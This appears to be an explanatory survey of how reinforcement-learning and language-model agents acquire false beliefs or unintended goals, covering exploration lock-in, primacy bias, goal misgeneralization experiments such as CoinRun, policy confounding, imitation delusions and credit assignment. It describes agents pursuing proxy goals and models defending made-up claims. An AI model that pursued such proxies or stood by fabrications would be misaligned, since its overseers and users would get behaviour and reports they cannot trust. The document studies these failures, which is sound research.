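The established method UCB1 solves the problem by letting optimism grow. It adds a bonus to each option's average:

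√(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of tries so far and n is the number of tries of a given option. After 100 tries of A and one failed try of B, the bonus is about 0.30 for A and 3.04 for B. If A has averaged 0.5, the agent scores A at 0.80 and B at 3.04, and tries B again. In practice it would have returned to B within the first ten tries. The agent eventually retries every neglected option because the option's bonus grows as t increases and its n stays the same.

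Random exploration is a less targeted remedy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), a deep Q-learning agent adjusts a search algorithm's settings while the algorithm runs. With the original reward, the agent's policy hardly changed from the start of training. Exploring at random in 20% to 50% of steps made almost no difference, while rescaling the reward produced the expected early changes. The researchers then tried reward shifting, which adds the same constant to every reward. A negative constant makes starting estimates near zero optimistic.

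Optimism is also harder to preserve in a neural network than in a table. Training on one action can lower the network's estimate for another the agent has never tried, so the optimism may be gone before the agent acts on it.

### Novelty bonuses

A novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common kinds. One is based on how often the agent has visited a state. The other is based on curiosity, often measured by how badly the agent predicted what it would find there.

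In the 20-move problem, a count-based bonus would soon fade at the side exit, which the agent visits constantly, but would stay high at the deepest point the agent has reached, so the agent would learn to return there and try both moves. The number of attempts it needs would then grow roughly in proportion to the length of the route, instead of doubling with each extra move. If this agent finds the goal and one without the bonus does not, missing experience is a good explanation for the second agent's failure, because the bonus adds no information about where the goal is.

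The bonus can also mislead the agent. Counting visits is useless if the agent never sees exactly the same image twice, so it needs a measure of similarity, which can be wrong. A bonus for prediction errors can keep the agent in front of a source of pure noise, such as a flickering screen, because noise never becomes predictable. Any bonus that remains large also competes with the real reward. Similarly, *POPE* (2026) reports that rewarding language models for variety for its own sake made few hard problems solvable and drove the models towards random output.

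Exploration is also harder outside a simulator, because a real drone can't crash thousands of times to learn which manoeuvres are safe. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), deep reinforcement learning still relies on rules of thumb for exploration, and no one has yet found a general way to make it safe, stable and efficient in continuous control.

### Policies that commit too early

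An agent can give up on an option without estimating its reward. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. After each action, the learner compares the reward with a number called the baseline, then makes the action more likely if the reward was higher and less likely if it was lower. The baseline doesn't change the average update, so researchers had mostly treated it as a way to reduce noise.

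Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that the baseline can determine which option the learner settles on. In their simplest problem, one option always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. With a baseline of −1, even a reward of 0 is above the baseline, so choosing the worse option makes the learner more likely to choose it again.

Suppose the learner starts with even chances and a step size of 0.5, and keeps picking the worse option. Under the update that Chung and colleagues studied, its chance of picking the better one falls like this:

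| Picks of the worse option so far | Chance of picking the better one next |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 6% |

The chance of picking the better option falls so quickly that the learner has about a 24% probability of never picking it. Chung and colleagues ran 100 learners for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. At the smallest step size, 5% of the learners got stuck on the worse option, compared with 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

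To rule out noise as the cause, the researchers compared a higher and a lower baseline whose updates had exactly the same variance. The problem had three options, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the learner began with less than a 1% chance of choosing the best. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled on the option with a reward of 0.7, while all 15 with the higher baseline reached the best option. The higher baseline makes the learner less likely to repeat actions it has just taken, so it keeps trying others for longer.

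They then had a separate rule choose the actions, so that the learner's preferences no longer affected its data. They proved that if this rule gives each action a high enough probability and the learner weights the results to compensate, the learner converges to the best option with any bounded baseline. This is strong evidence that the lock-in comes from choosing actions by current preference, although the proof covers only bandit problems.

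The evidence for problems with many states comes from a grid with four rooms. The agent starts in one corner room, the two adjacent rooms contain goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the furthest room contains a goal worth 1, which is still the most valuable after discounting. Agents with low baselines tended to commit early to poor policies, and those with the lowest baseline ended up reaching no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines led to better results, but not to the best policy.

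The researchers calculated the exact action values of the agent's current policy for every update, so errors in value estimation can't explain these failures. The values were correct for that policy, but the agent had stopped taking actions that would lead to the best goal. Its false belief is therefore implied by its behaviour.

The update rule determines whether such a lock-in is permanent. Chung and colleagues used the natural policy gradient, which makes larger changes after rare actions. With the ordinary policy gradient, *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that the learner reaches the best option if its step size is small enough, though a bad start can make this very slow. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to any constant step size. In one of its four-option examples, the earlier theory required a step size below about 0.00007. With large steps, the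 learner can still quickly become almost certain of one action and then hardly change for a long time. It eventually recovers, so its error comes from unfinished learning, but in a training run of ordinary length the error may look just like a delusion.

A learner that has stopped earning reward may not recover, even with a baseline. Without a baseline, an attempt that earns 0 produces no update, so a learner whose attempts all fail learns nothing from them. *Zero Collapse* (2026) studied tasks in which the reward drops abruptly to zero beyond a threshold. A learned baseline made training much steadier at a low learning rate, but some runs still failed when the learning rate was ten times higher.

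### Training too much on the first data

A bad start can also harm an agent that goes on to collect good experience. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained SAC, the standard agent for simulated robots, to make a four-legged robot run. After the first 100 steps, they updated one agent 100,000 times on those steps alone and then let it train normally. It had still not recovered almost a million steps later.

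No one would train an agent this way in practice, so the researchers also tested a milder version, with nine updates per step instead of the usual one. This agent did poorly too. They then gave all its data to a new agent with the same design and fresh random weights, which learned quickly. So the failed agent had gathered the experience it needed but could no longer learn from it.

Primacy bias, as Nikishin and colleagues call it, therefore differs from the lock-in in the two-option problem, where a new agent given the same data would calculate the same averages and make the same mistake. The two faults can reinforce each other, because an agent that learns badly also acts badly and then collects poorer data.

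The proposed remedy is to reset the last layers of the network, or all of it, at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. Resets help separate poor optimization from poor exploration, because they erase what the network has learned but add no new experience. In one sparse-reward task, where the agent must swing a pole upright, an agent without resets learned nothing even though about 2% of the attempts in its buffer had reached the goal. With resets, it learned a nearly optimal policy. The researchers concluded that the obstacle was "optimization rather than exploration".

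Resets raised average scores by about 26% on Atari games, and by 31% and 34% for two agents on simulated robots. These averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of runs. For SAC, one of those two agents, the margins of error overlapped. The gains were largest for agents that made many updates per step, as expected if overtraining were the cause. Emptying the buffer at each reset seriously harmed performance.

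Each reset also causes a brief collapse in performance, which would be a problem for a deployed agent. Someone has to choose how often to reset and how many layers to reset. On a task where the agent consistently succeeded without resets, they brought no major benefit. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's later tests of resets with MBPO also had mixed results.

A less drastic option is to go back only to the point where learning stalled. *Long-MDR* (2026) does this for a language-model agent. When the agent's choices keep narrowing while its reward stops rising, the method restores an earlier copy of the agent and resumes training with a lower learning rate and a stronger incentive to vary its actions.

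## A game in which two goals earned the same reward

An agent can explore well, learn from plenty of experience and still pursue the wrong goal, because two different goals can earn the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) built games in which this was true throughout training, then changed the games so that pursuing one goal no longer achieved the other. The agents kept their skills but mostly pursued the unintended goal.

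The researchers released a first version of this work in 2021. They distinguish two ways an agent can do badly in an unfamiliar environment. In a failure of capability, the agent gets stuck or acts more or less at random. In goal misgeneralization, it acts competently but earns little reward, apparently because it pursues a proxy goal that earned the same or nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training. The reward function contains no mistake, unlike when an agent exploits a badly written one.

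### CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the episode and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a few routes.

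Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in each level. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents trained with other random seeds did the same.

An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude policy that only moved right, sometimes jumping. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues compared their agent with one that treats the coin as invisible, and theirs missed the coin somewhat less often. The coin may therefore have had a slight effect on their agent's behaviour.

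When the researchers moved the coin in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably, and moving it more often helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeats the experiment, reports that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

### Cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues produced the same kind of failure in three other tasks.

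| Task | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a coloured object | A yellow line, placed at random | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

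In the first maze, the researchers also varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner. The agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always there.

Location can't explain the result in the second maze, because the yellow line could be anywhere during training. In the test, the agent had to choose between an object of the right colour and one of the right shape. It could not have learned from the reward which of the two mattered.

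In the third task, opening a chest uses up a key, and the agent earns reward only for opening chests. In a training level with three keys and six chests, for example, every key can open a chest, so collecting all the keys is a good plan. In a test level with six keys and three chests, three of the keys are useless, and fetching them delays the reward. The agent went out of its way to fetch them anyway. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

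### Why the reward could not separate the goals

Suppose reaching the coin is worth 1, and let α now be the share of training levels in which the coin is not at the end. An agent that always runs to the end, and never hits a coin by accident, loses 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is α.

If α is 0, the average loss is also 0. Both goals lead to the same behaviour and earn the same reward, so training on those levels can't favour the coin, however long it lasts. What the agent learns then depends on which goal is easier to learn with its network and training method. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy uses simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. For example, the agent can run right without recognising a coin, and it collects keys before it opens chests.

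If α is 0.001, the average loss from pursuing the wrong goal is 0.001, although the loss on a level that separates the goals is 1. An agent that also dies in one ordinary level out of 200 loses another 0.005 on average, so jumping better would raise its average reward five times as much as pursuing the right goal would. Training could eventually correct the goal, but anyone who stops when the average reward looks good will probably stop too soon.

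Additional information can settle which goal was intended. Armstrong and colleagues let their agent explore, without reward, 50 levels in which the coin had been moved. Their method, ACE, then produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the end of the level, and a person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of the levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two functions, without a person's help, got it in 65.42%. The company that developed ACE keeps the algorithm secret, which makes the result hard to check.

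In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to judge the agent's behaviour. They paused training in the cheese maze, ran the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere, and had the model choose between pairs of runs. They then learned a reward function from these choices and used it to guide the rest of training in the original mazes. The agent got better at finding moved cheese for seven of the region sizes they tried, but not when the region was a single cell. This fits the argument about α. Whoever supplies the reward, if the cheese is always in the corner, a reward for finding cheese and a reward for reaching the corner favour the same journeys.

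### Training against the worst levels

The problem barely shows in the average because rare levels get little weight. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proposed judging an agent by the levels where its regret is highest. Regret is the highest expected reward any policy could achieve on a level minus the agent's expected reward on that level.

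The theory considers a set of levels, a true goal and a proxy goal, with total reward scaled between 0 and 1. A level distinguishes the goals if a policy can be perfect for the proxy and still lose more than some amount C under the true goal. These levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets after training. In the remaining levels, every policy that is perfect for the proxy is also perfect for the true goal.

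Training rarely finds the best policy, so the theorems allow a tolerance, ε. According to the first theorem, if α is no larger than ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average reward in training, pursues the proxy perfectly, and loses more than βC after training. The proof uses the same calculation as for the coin. The policy loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss is at most α.

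With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.001, for example, the policy would count as good enough in training. If C is 0.9 and every later level distinguishes the goals, the policy would lose more than 0.9. The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but it doesn't prove that training will find it.

The alternative is to minimise the maximum regret. This is the regret the agent would have if an adversary, knowing the agent's policy, chose the levels where that regret is highest. If the agent's policy were to run to the end, the adversary would choose only levels with moved coins, and the average regret would rise from 0.001 to 1. The agent would have to learn to pursue the coin to reduce its regret.

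The second theorem is that any policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the lowest possible is also within ε of the best reward on every mixture of the same levels. This holds because the agent can see which level it is in, so a perfect policy would have no regret on any level. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on each level. The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see the whole level, because even the best policy may then have some regret.

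An adversary that minimized the agent's reward would work less well, because it could choose unsolvable levels, where every policy earns 0 and the agent learns nothing about its goal. Regret on those levels is 0, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing them.

Both the theory and the method assume that training can include levels where the two goals require different behavior, and that the reward is correct in those levels. A designer who never thought about coins in the middle of a level may not have written a reward that is correct for such levels.

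### What minimax regret fixed in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid games. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner of a maze. In the second, it is usually on a dish. The third is a version of keys and chests. They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested the agents on levels where the two goals call for different behavior.

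Ordinary training draws levels at random from a fixed mixture. The researchers compared it with two approximations to the adversary:

- PLR⊥ samples levels from the same mixture, estimates the regret on each, and keeps those with the highest regret for the agent to train on.
- ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the stored levels.

With ordinary training, the two goals had to differ in about 10% of training levels for the agent to learn the intended one in the corner game and in keys and chests, and in about 1% in the dish game. With fewer such levels, the agent did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy when the goals differed. Training much longer in the dish game helped only slightly. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

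The adversarial methods usually worked with smaller shares of levels that separated the goals. In the corner game, agents trained with any of these methods learned the right goal at a share of 1%. The best version, ACCEL with exact regret, worked in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. In most settings, the adversaries chose levels that separated the goals far more often than these levels appeared in the original mixture, which supports the proposed explanation for the improvement.

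Two kinds of failure remained. First, the adversary can miss revealing levels when they are rare. If one level in 100,000 separates the goals, a search through 10,000 levels has only about a 10% chance of finding one. Second, at α = 0 there are no revealing levels to find, and the edits in the main experiments could not turn an ordinary level into a revealing one. When the edits could create revealing levels, ACCEL led to the right goal even at α = 0.

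The adversary also has to estimate regret, which requires knowing the best possible reward on each level. The researchers could calculate this exactly in their small games, but in most environments no one can. The practical version instead uses the highest reward the agent has earned on that level. In keys and chests, the levels that separate the goals contain few chests, so the agent seldom earns a high reward there by luck. Its highest reward so far is then below the best possible, and the adversary underestimates its regret. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

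### Habits that create a misleading pattern

In CoinRun, the researchers put the coin at the end of the level. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) showed in *Bad Habits* that an agent's own behaviour can also make two things coincide in this way. They call this policy confounding.

The main example is the Frozen T-Maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal, and it must remember the colour to choose between a green and a purple goal at the far end. The correct goal gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one −1, and each step costs 0.1. The agent learns to take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Its position then reveals the colour, so it can forget the signal and still choose correctly every time.

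The researchers then tested the agent with ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed the agent from one path to the other. An agent that relied only on its position would choose the wrong goal every time. The signal, the goals and the reward stayed the same, and a wandering agent could have made the same journeys in the original maze.

They compared PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that learns only from its current policy's experience, with Deep Q-Networks that had large or small replay buffers.

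| Agent | Performance on ice once the agent had settled on its paths |
|---|---|
| PPO | Fell |
| PPO, with 20% of its actions replaced at random | Did not fall |
| Deep Q-Network with the last 100,000 experiences | Stayed optimal |
| Deep Q-Network with the last 10,000 experiences | Fell |
| Deep Q-Network with the last 10,000 experiences and 10% random actions | Stayed high |

PPO's performance on ice rose before it fell, so the agent had begun to learn the general rule and then lost it. The large buffer kept early journeys on which position did not reveal the colour, while the small buffer replaced them with recent ones. As in the tandem experiment, where one agent learned from another's play, data from a single settled policy did not include the experience the learner needed.

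Random actions don't always help. In Key2Door, the agent has to pick up a key near the start of a corridor and take it to a door at the end, but it can't see whether it holds the key. In training it always starts beside the key, so being near the door becomes a sign of having the key. PPO's performance fell again when the agent started near the door without the key, even with random actions added.

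All of these environments are small grids, and Suau and colleagues leave open how strong the effect is in realistic tasks. They cite earlier studies in which agents relied on timers, body posture or their own previous actions. *Breaking Habits* (2025) cites later evidence and stresses that such an agent fails on different routes through the same environment as well as in new environments.

### Whether the agent believed anything false

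Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train a CoinRun agent with an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the value of each state. The critic's estimates help train the actor. Running past a coin shows only what the agent does, so they examined both parts to find out what it estimated.

Across 950 images from different points in the levels, with and without a visible coin, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference. The high estimates were accurate in training, because an agent at the end was always about to get the coin. When the coin is elsewhere, the high estimate at the end is a false belief in the strict sense, since the critic is supposed to predict reward and there is none at the end. It is also a delusion, because no training level could correct it.

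But this false belief does not explain the actor's behavior. The researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall, so an actor that followed the critic's values would have stopped there or come back to it. Instead, the actor kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it. It had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the end wall.

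The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the coin experiment as a case of a model drawing an incorrect general lesson from its training data, and says the agent went to the coin's original location. But in the wall test the actor did not stop at that location, which suggests it followed a simpler rule.

An evaluator like the one Zhao and colleagues built would not catch this error by checking feasibility. Zhao argues that better feasibility estimates make an agent less likely to favour bad targets, including those that result from goal misgeneralization. However, the agent can and does reach the end of a CoinRun level, and its mistake is about how valuable that target is.

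Another interpretation is that the actor had no goal, only a habit of moving right. Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal definition to try to distinguish these two possibilities. It compares how well a path fits an agent that pursues some goal with how well it fits a "device" that follows a fixed rule. They tested the definition on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The calculated probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's old location and 0.07 for a mostly random path.

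This test cannot show whether the CoinRun agent had a goal or only a habit. The researchers wrote the paths themselves, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments. The devices could respond only to the type of cell directly in front of them, so the test would classify a more complex habit, such as heading for one corner from anywhere, as a goal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition requires the agent to earn low reward but does not specify how low.

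Identifying the goal an agent has learned is also difficult. The 89% preference for the yellow gem looked like a preference for colour over shape, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the agent's input image had made the lines invisible about half the time and the gems only about a fifth of the time. They then trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze that corrected this problem.

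When the choice was between a red line and the yellow gem, most agents still preferred the gem, but many preferred the line when it was green. The agent receives red, green and blue as separate images, and yellow appears in both the red and green ones, so an agent that had learned to spot the yellow line in the green image would also respond to a green line. Which image an agent relied on varied with its random seed, and one agent in a group of 512 had a strong preference that none of the others shared. The apparent preference for yellow therefore largely reflected an arbitrary way of detecting an object.

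In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with the cheese in a five-by-five region at the upper right. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the upper-right corner split, the agent reached the cheese about 71% of the time. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the routes split, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close by.

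They also found 11 channels, or groups of values in one layer of the network, that tracked where the cheese was. When they replaced these values with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the most likely action at the split changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the other maze had the cheese in the same place. Changing one of the layer's 32,768 values could often send the agent towards a chosen spot.

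The location of the cheese affected the agent's choices, so a fixed habit of going to the upper right can't explain these results. A single wrong goal can't explain them either, because the same network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The channels represent where the cheese is, but a habit of turning towards nearby cheese would need the same information, and nothing in the experiment shows that the network estimates what the cheese is worth.

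Newer evidence suggests that such preferences are at least orderly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze, or two in sequence. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, most of which it had never had to choose between. They gave each object a single score for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the pairs not used to calculate them. Agents that behaved erratically outside training would not produce such consistent rankings.

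The preferences also depended on the agent's earlier training. An agent that had learned to pursue one object still favoured that object's features after training on another. A simple model of this process, fitted only to agents with one training stage, could predict the preferences of agents with two. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the yellow-gem result. But Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek had shown that a new seed can reverse a preference.

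Habits could also produce a consistent ranking, because some features may trigger a stronger response than others. All of Brown and Young's agents used PPO, in which the actor can choose actions without estimating any reward. Brown and Young name agents such as the Deep Q-Network as an important next test. Those agents choose actions based on their value estimates, so a preference for the wrong object would have to appear in those estimates.

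## Language-model agents: copied actions and rewards only at the end

Most of the agents described so far began with random weights and learned from reward. A language-model agent first learns to predict text written by people, and is trained with reward later. Copying people can give the agent false beliefs if those people knew something it doesn't. A single reward at the end of a long attempt can also give it false beliefs, because the reward doesn't show which steps earned it.

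### Copying an expert who knew more

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the copying problem with an example of two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

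The model predicts the expert's games as well as possible. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a 50% chance. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, and it is always right.

The error appears when the model picks a box itself. It samples the pick from its own prediction, which amounts to tossing a coin, and then treats the pick as if the expert had made it. It therefore predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picks, although the true chance is 50%. This is an auto-suggestive delusion, in which a model takes its own action as evidence about a fact that did not influence the action.

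In symbols, let o be the hidden fact, a the action and s the result. From the expert's records, the model learns

P(s | a) = Σ P(s | a, o) P(o | a)

where the sum runs over the possible hidden facts. If the model acts without knowing o, the true probability is

Σ P(s | a, o) P(o)

The two sums differ only in their weights. In the first, the expert's choice of box 1 puts all the weight on the arrangement with the prize in box 1, so the sum is 1. In the second, each arrangement gets half the weight, so the sum is 1/2.

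To fix this, Ortega and colleagues use the second sum for the model's own actions, so that the model learns from what follows an action but not from the fact that it took the action. This calculation requires knowing which hidden facts influenced the expert. Ordinary reinforcement-learning agents avoid the problem because they don't treat their own actions as something to predict.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a language model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Because the guess is now part of the text, the model continues as if someone who knew the author had written the name. This may explain why some language models defend claims they made up, but Douglas and colleagues tested the idea only in small games.

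### The padlock experiment

The padlock has 15 switches, which start in random positions. The player flips one switch per turn, and the padlock opens when all 15 match a secret code. The first ten settings of the code are the same in every game, but the last five are random. The experts in the training records knew the whole code, so they never needed more than 15 moves. A model trained on these records can learn the first ten settings but cannot infer the last five.

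In a smaller version with three unknown settings, a player who flips those three switches one after another passes through four of the eight combinations, so the chance that one of them is right is 50%. The model assigns success a probability of nearly 100%, because an expert who had made those moves would have opened the padlock.

Douglas and colleagues measured the delusion in the full game as the KL divergence between the model's predicted probabilities and the true ones. The divergence is zero if the two match, and 1.39 if the model is certain of an event that has a one-in-four chance. They then trained the model further on its own games, each labelled as a success or a failure.

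| Training data | Delusion measure | Accuracy in finding the code |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.39 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then the model's own games | 0.18 | 17.1% |
| Random games only | Not reported | 0.05% |

The false belief shrank to about an eighth of its original size, but the model barely got better at opening the padlock. Flipping the last five switches one after another covers six of the 32 combinations, or about 19%, which is close to both scores. The retrained model apparently learned that it often fails, but not how to search the remaining combinations.

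With expert games alone, the false belief is a delusion, because those games contain no failures that could correct it. Training on the model's own games supplies those failures, much as the passive agent in the tandem experiment needed some of its own play. Douglas and colleagues also prove that a model retrained on its own actions learns the second of the two sums. Their experiment is less conclusive, because the retrained model also had twice as many training steps. A control trained for the same number of steps on expert games alone would have distinguished the effect of the model's own games from the effect of longer training.

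### Expecting to play badly later

Copying can also give a model a false belief about its own future moves. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence and illustrate it with a card game. The player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. A player who chooses three diamonds always wins. One who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever the later choices, and one who starts with a diamond but later chooses a heart always loses.

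Suppose a model learns to imitate the winners among random players. Random players who start with a diamond win a quarter of their games, while those who start with a heart win half. Two-thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, so the model starts with a diamond only one time in three. But if it did start with a diamond, it would always win, because it would play two more diamonds, as every winner who started that way did. The model chooses its first move based on how often random players win after it, which underestimates how well the model itself would play later.

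Retraining the model on its own wins corrects this. The chance that it starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and then 8/9 over four rounds. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this retraining leads to an optimal policy in finite games, provided the first policy has some chance of trying each action.

They also retrained a model on its own games of tic-tac-toe. After two rounds of retraining, its average score when moving first against a random opponent had risen from 0.71 to 0.83, but its measured incoherence ended slightly higher than it began. The experiment therefore does not show that reducing incoherence improved the model's play.

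### Comparing several attempts at one task

Developers often train language models further by rewarding correct final answers. For example, a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model makes several attempts at each task, and the group's average reward is the baseline for each attempt.

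If one attempt in eight succeeds, the baseline is 0.125. The successful attempt's reward is 0.875 above it and each failure's is 0.125 below it, so only the successful attempt becomes more likely. GRPO usually rescales these differences without changing their signs. Every step of an attempt gets the same credit, whether or not it helped.

If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from their rewards. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, this happens in 0.99⁸, or about 92%, of groups. Making 32 attempts instead of eight lowers the share to about 72% but takes four times the computation. With a 10% chance of success, only 43% of groups of eight contain no success. The model also learns nothing when all eight attempts succeed, which happens in about 66% of groups if the task is so easy that each attempt has a 95% chance of success.

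The model can therefore get stuck much like the simple learners that gave up on the better option after a bad start.

### When a bad ending discredits a good question

Even when attempts have different outcomes, the final reward can give individual steps the wrong credit. This matters most in tasks where an agent must ask questions over many turns before it can answer. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, studied agents that lose track of what they have learned from the answers and start asking useless or repeated questions. The researchers call the growing error in an agent's beliefs "belief deviation". A "belief trap" is a set of beliefs from which the agent, on average, makes no further progress.

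Suppose an agent trains with PPO, whose critic estimates the chance of success after each turn. A useful first question raises this estimate from 0.2 to 0.5. The agent then misreads the answer and asks five useless questions, each of which lowers the estimate by 0.1, and the attempt fails. If later changes in the estimate count in full toward the first question's credit, that credit is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so training makes the agent less likely to ask a useful question. Without the five later turns, the credit would be +0.3.

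Zou and colleagues prove that a long enough run of useless steps at the end can make the expected credit for earlier steps negative. The theorem assumes that the critic's estimate follows the agent's confidence in the truth and that this confidence keeps falling in the trap. A related theorem about how agents enter the trap assumes that their errors grow as their beliefs get further from the truth. More than 150,000 samples from one task fitted that pattern above a certain level of error, but the researchers chose that level after looking at the data.

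A more direct test of the effect on credit used failed attempts from a fixed policy. Cutting off the useless endings raised the average credit for the first 500 tokens (words or parts of words), and allowing more turns lowered it. Since the policy stayed the same, this is good evidence that long endings cause the loss of credit. But the average covers all early tokens, so it doesn't show that useful questions in particular lost credit.

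Their remedy, T³, stops a training attempt when it detects that progress has stalled. They tested it on five tasks with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters.

| What the agent must find | When T³ stops the attempt | PPO | PPO with T³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden number | A guess contradicts earlier feedback | 91.6 | 94.0 |
| Hidden logic circuits | Three turns in a row rule out no candidates | 61.7 | 77.8 |
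| The explanation of a strange story | Five questions in a row get the answer "unknown" | 28.8 | 36.9 |
| A user's taste in films | The agent's estimate gets worse twice in a row | 42.0 | 49.0 |
| A film that suits the user | The agent's estimate gets worse twice in a row | 24.3 | 38.0 |

The story scores measure word overlap with the correct explanation, and the other scores are success rates in percent. With GRPO, the success rate for finding the hidden number rose from 61.3% to 91.4%.

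Shortening attempts might help regardless of where they stop, so the researchers also stopped attempts at random. In the circuit task, a 10% chance of stopping at each step raised success from 61.7% to 69.0%, a little under half of T³'s gain. A 50% chance lowered success to 13.2%. In the film-taste task, random stopping did worse than T³ when it cut about as many attempts short. Shortening therefore explains part of T³'s improvement, but the timing also matters.

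For the two film tasks, T³ uses the user's true tastes to decide when to stop, which would often be unknown in practice. Another version stops when the agent's estimate is barely changing. Its success rate in the film-taste task was between 44.3% and 50.7%, depending on the threshold, compared with 42.0% for PPO alone.

### Learning to ignore the answers

An attempt can also fail because the agent asks weak questions and makes poor use of the answers, and each weakness can hide the other. Zou, Chen and colleagues measured these two skills separately in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026). Their tasks included MediQ, in which the agent questions a simulated patient before choosing an answer to a medical question, and a task about a user's preferences. In both, reward rose during training, but the agent's questions became no more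 informative and sometimes less.

The researchers then kept the questions and answers fixed and replaced only the agent's belief updates, using either hand-written rules or a stronger model's updates. The correlation between informative questions and final reward became much stronger, which shows that weak updating was one reason the reward had failed to favour good questions.

In a second test, the researchers replaced all of the patient's answers in MediQ with "Unknown".

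| Agent | Score with real answers | Score with "Unknown" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 |
| After reward training | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 |

The trained agent did better without answers than the untrained agent did with them, so most of what it had learned didn't depend on the interview. Changing the answers isolates their effect on each agent's score, but it doesn't show why training reduced this effect. The trained agent also stuck to its first judgement more often, which fits the researchers' explanation but is only a correlation.

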